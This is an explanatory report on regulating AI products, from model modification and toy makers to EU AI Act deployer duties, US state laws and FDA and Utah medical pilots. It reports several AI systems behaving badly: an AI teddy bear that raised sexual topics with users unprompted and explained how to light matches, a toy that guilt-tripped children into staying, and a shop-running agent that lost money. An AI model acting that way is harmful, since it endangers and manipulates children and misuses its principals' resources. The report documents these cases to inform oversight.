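| Regulate modifications through the model developer | Require it to limit what customers may change | Concentrates on a few well-funded companies | The developer cannot foresee every change and may forbid harmless ones |
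| Add no new regulation | Publish voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies | Keeps the rules narrow | May not be enough to reduce the risk |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both model developers and the firms that modify their models. They also want any regulation of model developers to cover the risks from modification. Meanwhile, they say, governments should monitor the firms that modify models and be ready to impose limited duties on those that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

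Regulating modifications through the developer works best for hosted models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer block changes, so a law would have to apply to the people who make them. Those people may be anonymous or live abroad, so direct regulation is weakest for published models, even though these models need it most. A rule on the original release would be easier to enforce.

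Voluntary guidance suits firms like the medical start-up, which might weaken a model's safeguards by accident and would want to know, but it would have no effect on someone who removed them deliberately.

The analysis leaves out firms that use a model without modifying it. A toy maker, for example, may add little more than a voice and a character to a standard model, yet offer it to users its developer never intended it for. Rules on modification do not apply to the toy maker, so any limits on this use have to come from the developer's usage policy.

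### OpenAI's usage policy and the teddy bear

A usage policy is a form of private regulation. The model developer writes the rules, looks for violations and punishes them by closing accounts, and can act within hours and in any country. FoloToy's bear was a test of how well OpenAI regulated the use of its models.

In the long conversations, researchers introduced a sexual topic and Kumma, running GPT-4o, explained it in increasing detail. It then brought up sexual topics they had not mentioned and asked which the user would most like to try. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but were surprised by how readily the bear continued.

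Before publishing, they asked OpenAI, which did not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, about companies that use those models in children's products. OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe", and said that it monitored its services for violations. The report came out on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that FoloToy had broken OpenAI's policies (Michigan Public, 2025).

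A consumer group found the violation by buying the bear and talking to it. OpenAI has not indicated in its public statements that its own monitoring had noticed anything. OpenAI's ban could not stop the bear from running Mistral's model, which had produced the instructions for lighting a match.

FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit of all its products. It resumed sales later that month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore reported that customers could now choose OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But AFP found that FoloToy's website named a different supplier, the Coze platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that the suspension remained in force, while FoloToy still claimed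 to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim or opened another account.

When PIRG tested Kumma again in December 2025, the bear no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light a match. Outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension, the bad publicity, the change of model or FoloToy's new safeguards caused this improvement.

PIRG also checked how easily a banned company could return. It applied for developer accounts with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. They also found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, despite Google's ban on products for minors.

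OpenAI replied that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors and acts against developers who break its rules. But classifiers work from text, and a sexual conversation that is acceptable for an adult looks much the same when the user is a child with a toy, so the model developer needs to know what the product is. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, suggested that AI companies at least keep a list of customers who say they are making products for children. A company could then test those products itself. This would be far cheaper than the identity checks OpenAI already runs on security researchers.

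A year later the same problems were still common. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that PIRG's November 2026 tests again found toys discussing sex, kitchen knives and matches. That month the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds, which answered a question about sex with a message meant for someone at risk of self-harm. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could find out who made the toy. If a toy like this uses a hosted model, the model's developer may be the only company that can trace the toy's maker, through the account that pays for the model.

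By early December, Amazon had removed many children's AI toys from its website, including products from Miko and Curio, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling such toys. A shop can buy and test the finished toy, and its ban applies whichever model the toy uses. But Amazon's approval process is no more public than OpenAI's enforcement. The campaign group Fairplay told Giella (*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026) that a few toys were still on the site and that it was unclear how Amazon would approve others. Tangermann reports that eBay had not done the same.

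### Applications that act as agents

An agent can spend money or change records before anyone reads its answer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The model found suppliers and adjusted the stock to suit employees' tastes, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave large discounts to people who asked. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

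An agent can fail at a task even when most of its steps are reasonable. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The application developer therefore has to test the agent on whole tasks, including tests in which people try to trick it.

It also has to decide what the agent may do. If the start-up wanted its assistant to order drugs, it could let the assistant prepare an order but require a doctor to sign it. It could limit the assistant to the record of the patient being treated, block large or unusual orders, and log every action so staff can trace and reverse mistakes. These limits would still apply if someone hid a malicious instruction in a patient's notes.

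Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but the heaviest duties apply only if the agent is part of certain regulated products or is meant for a listed use, such as hiring. These duties would not normally apply to an agent that makes purchases for a company, however much it can spend. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness are poorly suited to agents, and that its rules on human oversight fit poorly with systems designed to work largely alone.

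General-purpose agents also make it easier to trigger Article 25 by accident. An office worker could ask the shopping agent to sort job applications, and the employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without buying or building anything new. The application developer can reduce this risk by blocking such tasks in the software rather than only prohibiting them in the terms, which few users read.

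### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots offer friendship or romance, and users may return to them every day. Some American states began to regulate these chatbots after lawsuits over the deaths of young users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to any operator that makes a companion chatbot available in the state, so an application developer cannot pass its duties to the company that trained the model.

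The law covers systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and simple voice assistants. The operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
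- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to take part in sexual acts;
- from July 2027, report each year how many times it referred users to a crisis service.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A similar New York law has been in force since November 2025 and requires the three-hour reminder for adults as well. The EU AI Act has no category for companions, but their providers must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

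SB 243 would probably have done little about Kumma. The bear introduced itself as the child's "best AI friend", so it may well have counted as a companion. But the law's rules on sexual content cover images and direct encouragement, while Kumma gave spoken explanations. They also apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, and FoloToy stated no age range for its teddy bear. The law has no rule about knives or matches, and few small children would talk to a toy long enough to hear the reminders it requires every three hours.

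SB 243 also does not address designs that make it hard for a child to stop using a product. When a researcher asked the Miko 3 robot how it would feel if the user left, it replied that it "would feel very sad". At other times it started a music video when the researcher wanted to go and play with friends. An application developer can easily remove this behaviour, but one that earns money from subscriptions has a commercial reason to keep it.

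California has since gone further. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills on children's internet use in September 2026 that includes limits on chatbot sessions. Another law will ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), on the trade blog toynews-online.biz, reports that the ban starts on 1 January and covers toys for children under 16.

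A ban means parents and regulators don't have to judge each toy's safeguards, which the tests of 2025 and 2026 found unreliable. But besides careless makers and toys that pose as a best friend, it also blocks careful makers and toys that teach a foreign language. Four years would give researchers time to study how such toys affect young children, since there is still little evidence. The ban would be more useful if the state also decided what a toy maker must prove before it can sell again.

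## Putting an AI system to use in an organisation

The start-up has built and tested its medical assistant, and the hospital must now decide whether to use it. The hospital is also considering a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Under the EU AI Act, the hospital would be the deployer of both. The Act would probably class both as high-risk, the assistant because software that suggests diagnoses and doses is normally a medical device, and the ranking program because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

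That difference affects the hospital's duties to the people concerned. Most of the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* apply to every high-risk system, but the duty to inform the people affected by a decision applies only to listed uses. The assessment required by the Commission's *Article 27* also applies only to listed uses.

| Task | Provision | Medical assistant | Ranking program |
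|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether AI suits the job | None | No duty | No duty |
| Question the supplier | None | No duty | No duty |
| Assess the effect on people | Article 27 | No | Yes, if the hospital is public or provides a public service |
| Assign a competent overseer | Article 26(2) | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the people affected by decisions | Article 26(11) | No | Yes |
| Keep logs | Article 26(6) | Yes | Yes |
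| Watch for failures, report incidents and stop the system | Article 26(5) | Yes | Yes |

The answers for the assistant would change if it also ranked emergency patients by urgency, because the Act lists that use too.

### Before signing the contract

No article requires the hospital to consider whether it needs AI. It should first measure how well it performs now, including its existing checks for mistakes. If its doctors get the dose wrong in three of every 1,000 prescriptions and pharmacists catch two of the three, the assistant has to improve on one error in 1,000. The hospital should also compare the assistant with other ways of spending the money, such as hiring a pharmacist for the night shift.

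Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the hospital should read them before it buys. If they limit the assistant to adults, the children's ward cannot use it, however well it seems to work there. The hospital can then put its own questions to the start-up:

- Which model does the assistant run on, and who decides when that changes?
- How often does it suggest a wrong dose for patients with kidney disease, and who measured this?
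- What failures have other hospitals reported?
- Who holds the logs, and for how long?
- How quickly will somebody respond to a report of a dangerous suggestion at three in the morning?

If the start-up has no figure for kidney patients, it has probably not run the test. The hospital can run its own test without risk to patients. For a month, the assistant could produce suggestions that nobody on the wards sees, while pharmacists compare them with the doses doctors prescribed.

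Such a trial also tests the hospital's own records. Article 26(4) makes deployers responsible for ensuring that any input data they control is relevant and representative. If one ward records patients' weight in pounds and the assistant is set up for kilograms, it will suggest more than twice the right dose of some drugs, and the hospital will be at fault.

### Assessing the effect on people

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. *Recital 96* includes healthcare, education and housing among these services. Banks that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also carry out an assessment.

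An ordinary employer does not have to make this assessment, even if it is a supermarket chain running the same ranking program on fifty times as many applicants. Data protection law would probably require a narrower one, however.

For the ranking program, the hospital would describe how it fills nursing vacancies, how often it would use the program and for how long. It would identify which groups the program might harm, such as nurses who trained abroad or took several years off to raise children, and how. It would explain who oversees the program and what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how a rejected applicant can complain. The hospital would send the results to the national authority and update them when something changes.

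The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and Article 27 does not require the hospital to consult nurses or to drop the program if the findings are bad. The assessment is most useful if the hospital does it before committing to buy the program.

To check whether the program disadvantages an ethnic group, the hospital needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law makes this information hard to collect and use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, now lets deployers use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The regulation does not require deployers to do this testing. It also lets them refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating its contents, and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire.

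### Can a doctor catch the assistant's mistakes?

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It wants companies to record the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they call next and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

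Even a reviewer with good documentation may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with help from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

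| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six diagnostic cases to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. All the doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because both groups had AI suggestions, the trial measured the effect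 of bad advice relative to good advice, not relative to having no AI. Since the omnibus, the Act has required organisations only to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee any particular level of it.

The hospital can use its logs to see whether doctors are checking the assistant's suggestions properly. If tests show that 3% of the assistant's doses are wrong, doctors should reject about 30 of every 1,000. If they reject only two, they have accepted at least 28 wrong doses. The hospital could also plant errors in training exercises with invented patients and count how many each doctor catches. For the most dangerous drugs, doctors could enter their own dose before seeing the assistant's, which takes longer but ensures they form their own view.

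Asking the assistant to justify a dose is a weaker check. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model can give a plausible explanation that need not reflect how it reached its answer. They also expect after-the-fact supervision to work poorly for agents.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it, such as its overseer, can absorb the blame even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and had about four minutes to work out what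 was wrong, but much of the public criticism fell on them.

A doctor with ninety seconds per patient could end up in the same position. Approving a dose would make them answerable for an error they had almost no chance of noticing, and the record that IAPP recommends would mainly help others find someone to blame. The hospital should therefore check before launch that doctors can see the data behind each suggestion, have time to read it and can reject the suggestion without asking a manager. If they can't, the hospital should treat the assistant as working without human oversight and decide whether it is safe enough to use that way.

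### Notices, logs and warning signs

Article 26(11) requires the hospital to tell applicants that it uses the ranking program. If it later used the program to choose nurses for promotion, it would also have to tell the nurses and their representatives beforehand. It has no such duty towards patients whose doctors use the assistant, though a line on the prescription disclosing this would be easy to add and might prompt a patient to question a strange dose.

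The six-month minimum for keeping logs covers only those under the deployer's control. If the start-up stores the logs on its own servers, the hospital may have nothing to keep, so the contract should require the start-up to give the hospital a copy. Six months is also short for medicine, where a patient may complain a year after treatment. A useful log shows the patient data the assistant received, the version of the model, the dose it suggested and what the doctor did with that suggestion.

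The hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using the assistant. For example, it might suspend the assistant after one life-threatening suggestion, or if the share of wrong doses doubles in a month. Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that normal use of a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority. Staff are more likely to suspend the assistant promptly if they have practised working without it.

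### How far an incident report travels

Under the Act, a serious incident is a failure that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Age discrimination breaches fundamental rights, so if the hospital discovers that the ranking program has been rejecting almost every applicant over 50, it must immediately tell the program's provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

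The provider must investigate the incident and make its own report. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it normally has up to 15 days to report, or 10 if somebody has died. It has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" of people's rights. It may send an incomplete report first. The authority must act within seven days and inform the European Commission.

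If the hospital cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The hospital would then have to explain a program it did not build, so it has good reason to ask for an emergency contact before signing.

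Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the company that trained the underlying model. If the fault is in the model, the provider may fix its own program while other firms' products go on rejecting older applicants. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, but they cannot track incidents they don't know about. Freshfields points out that the draft guidance does not cover this duty. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report details such as the dates and the resulting harm only to the best of their knowledge, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

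Evidence of what caused a fault can also be lost. During an investigation, a provider must tell the authorities before changing its system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule does not bind the model developer, which could update a hosted model the next day and make the fault impossible to reproduce.

Information about near misses is shared even less. If a pharmacist stops a fatal dose, nobody is harmed, so there is no serious incident to report. The Act leaves the reporting of injuries from medical devices mostly to the separate rules on those devices.

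Contracts can fill much of this gap. The hospital could require the start-up to forward reports of suspected model faults, including near misses, to the model developer within a few days. Each report should give the model version, the input with patients' details removed, and the output. The start-up would in turn need the developer to promise to preserve the old version and warn other customers. A start-up may be reluctant to disclose its product's failures, so the hospital should also ask for proof that it has forwarded each report.

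### When the European duties begin

The duties in Articles 26 and 27 do not apply yet. Those for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 26 and 27 for listed uses, including the ranking program |
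| 2 August 2028 | Article 26 for AI in regulated products, including the medical assistant |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The omnibus left the starting date of Article 73 at 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply, so it probably has little effect for now.

The high-risk rules make an exception for older systems. They will not apply to a ranking program that a supplier puts on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. The exception covers every later copy of the same design, so the supplier could sell the program to new customers in 2029, and a private employer could use it without any of the duties in Article 26. Only programs intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

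This gives suppliers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving their products. Suppliers that build on hosted models may not benefit for long, since a new model could well count as a significant change. A private hospital that buys before the deadline can still write the duties into its contract and internal rules.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it, and a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement, according to LawFuel.

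The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed it 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Robert Rodriguez, the new law's sponsor, told reporters that the old one was "pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law.

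The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises what deployers must do:

- tell people when they interact with such technology;
- explain its role in plain language within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone;
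- let that person correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider;
- keep records for at least three years.

Developers must describe the technology's intended uses, known limitations and training data to deployers, and tell them about important changes. Colorado's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

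Colorado's law would give a nurse rejected by the ranking program more immediate help than Articles 26 and 27, because she could ask for a person to review the decision. But she would have to notice a problem and request the review. If the program marks down everyone over 50, each applicant sees only their own rejection, while an assessment before use might reveal the pattern. The human reviewer may also just agree with the program.

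### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The audits do not cover age or disability.

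For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) separately searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

These figures do not prove that most employers broke the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, whereas the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a company whose recruiters glance at the ranking before rejecting people can argue that the recruiters made the decision. An employer without a published audit may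 be breaking the law, using no such tool, or relying on that argument, and an outsider cannot tell which.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, although other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below that. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a published audit showing discrimination could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is safer. Many employers also lack data on applicants' race and sex. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

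Enforcement was weak as well. The city agency relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has screened them. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, the comptroller said in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations.

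Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools because of the law, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, which the audits do not measure.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would close one of New York's loopholes, because a provider could not avoid high-risk status merely by putting a person in the process, according to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. But a provider can still exempt its own system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency warned in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that the AI Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. Unlike a New York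 employer, the provider must write down its reasons, register the system and show the authorities its assessment if they ask. EU inspectors can therefore start from a list of companies that claimed an exemption, which New York's inspectors never had.

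## Rules for medicine, finance and the military

The same general-purpose model could suggest drug doses in a hospital, summarise loan applications in a bank and sort intelligence reports for an army. Hospitals, banks and armies had rules about dangerous mistakes long before they used AI, and those rules still apply. Outside regulators enforce them in medicine and finance.

These regulators know a great deal about the harm they are trying to prevent. A medical regulator, for example, has decades of reports on how faulty devices injure people. Regulators can also withdraw permission. A licensing board can stop a doctor from practising and a financial supervisor can restrict a bank's business, so doctors and banks answer their questions promptly.

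The weakness of sector regulators is that each sees only its own sector. Suppose a medical assistant and a bank's lending software use the same model, which sometimes drops a digit from a long number. The medical regulator would hear about wrong doses and the bank supervisor about wrong loan amounts. Neither supervises the company that trained the model, and they might never discover that the fault was the same.

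### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some programs that help clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program escapes the device rules only if it meets all four conditions:

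1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

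In an ordinary clinic, the start-up's assistant might meet these conditions, because it reads notes and test results and a doctor makes the decision. The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer several options, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic.

But the hospital wants the assistant for its emergency department, where it would probably count as a medical device. The FDA thinks a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The start-up could therefore fall under different rules depending on which department it designs the product for.

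The fourth condition is also difficult to meet for anyone who builds on another company's model. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software, so that doctors can judge whether those data represent their patients. The start-up can describe its own tests but may know little about the text the developer used to train the model.

If the assistant counts as a medical device, the start-up will usually need the FDA's permission to sell it, although many low-risk devices are exempt. To get permission, the makers of many devices show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, while the riskiest devices normally need clinical trials.

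### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to a device can require a new application, which would be slow for software that its maker retrains every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can submit a plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop, test and install them, and how they could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

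The start-up might plan to retrain its assistant every year on new patient records. It would test each version on the same 2,000 cases and release it only if it made no more errors than the previous version, both overall and among patients with kidney disease. If the start-up later wanted to offer the assistant for children, it would probably have to apply again, because the plan covers only adults.

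These plans suit changes that the maker controls. If the model developer retires its hosted model, the start-up must move to a replacement that did not exist when it wrote the plan. The tests in the plan would still be useful, but the FDA might reasonably treat a different model as a different device. If the developer changed the hosted model without notice, the start-up would be selling a changed device without having followed its plan.

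The FDA has not decided how to treat devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the paper's idea of judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

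### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The patient photographs their face and answers questions about their medical history, and the app scores the acne's severity (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

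The app can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists these limits in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that normally enforces the rule agrees.

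In Nolla's case, that agency is Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which also licenses doctors. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from the app's launch and states that Utah does not endorse the product. Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name.

The app appears to fail two of the FDA's conditions, because it analyses pictures of skin and gives its advice to patients. The condition on images covers any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, including an ordinary phone photograph. Failing these conditions does not in itself make the app illegal, since the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software.

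Utah says its agreements cover only state law and do not affect the FDA's powers. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described the same uncertainty about an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Penn LDI argued that Doctronic's system is a device under FDA guidance, while Utah and Doctronic said that prescribing is part of practising medicine, which states regulate.

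### What can 500 prescriptions reveal?

According to Bruce, a physician approves each of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions before it goes out, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes stricter checks. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first, and monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions in the final stage. Doctors can stop approving prescriptions in advance only once the app has agreed with them at least 95% of the time and has missed no condition that should have stopped it.

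Suppose the app makes a serious mistake, such as treating another skin disease as acne, in a fraction *p* of cases, independently each time, and the reviewing doctors always notice. The chance that they see at least one such mistake in *n* prescriptions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True rate of serious mistakes | Chance of seeing one in the first 100 | Chance of seeing one in the next 400 |
|---|---|---|
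| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose an app that was wrong in 5% of cases, but more than a third of the time it would miss an app that was wrong in 1%. If doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 3%. Finding none in the next 400 would lower that limit to about 0.75%.

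Neither stage is likely to reveal a mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 prescriptions would contain it, yet it would affect about 100 patients if the app went on to write 100,000 prescriptions. That may be tolerable for a mild skin cream, but 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

The real figures are probably worse, because reviewers miss some mistakes. If doctors notice only half of the serious ones, the chance of detecting a serious mistake rate of one in 100 during the first stage falls from 63% to 39%. Doctors also see the same photographs and answers as the app. If a patient does not know she is pregnant, the app and both doctors may approve the same unsuitable cream, and the state would record this as agreement.

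The 95% test is also fairly easy to pass by luck. If Utah applied it only to the first 100 prescriptions, an app that doctors disagreed with on 7% of prescriptions would pass about 29% of the time. The requirement to miss no stopping condition is more useful because it concerns the mistakes most likely to hurt someone.

In the second stage, unlike the first, doctors review prescriptions weekly after the app has issued them, so a patient may use the wrong cream for several days before anyone notices. Later, if the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors audited 10%, they would come across a one-in-1,000 mistake about once every ten months. Utah also requires a full review of any reported injury, which may catch such a mistake sooner if the patient realises the prescription caused the injury.

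Utah asks for more evidence in a pilot that renews psychiatric prescriptions. Clinicians check the first 250 of Legion Health's renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that agreement must be above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second. If clinicians found no serious mistakes, the true rate would probably be below about 1.2% after the first stage and 0.3% after the second. Renewing a prescription is simpler than starting one, but a mistake with a psychiatric drug can do much more damage than a mistake with acne cream, so the larger samples make sense.

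A sample can also include too few cases of a particular kind to show much about them. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, and originally it could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Utah has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group. If most of the patients in Nolla's few hundred cases are young and have light skin, those cases would show little about how well the app reads photographs of darker skin.

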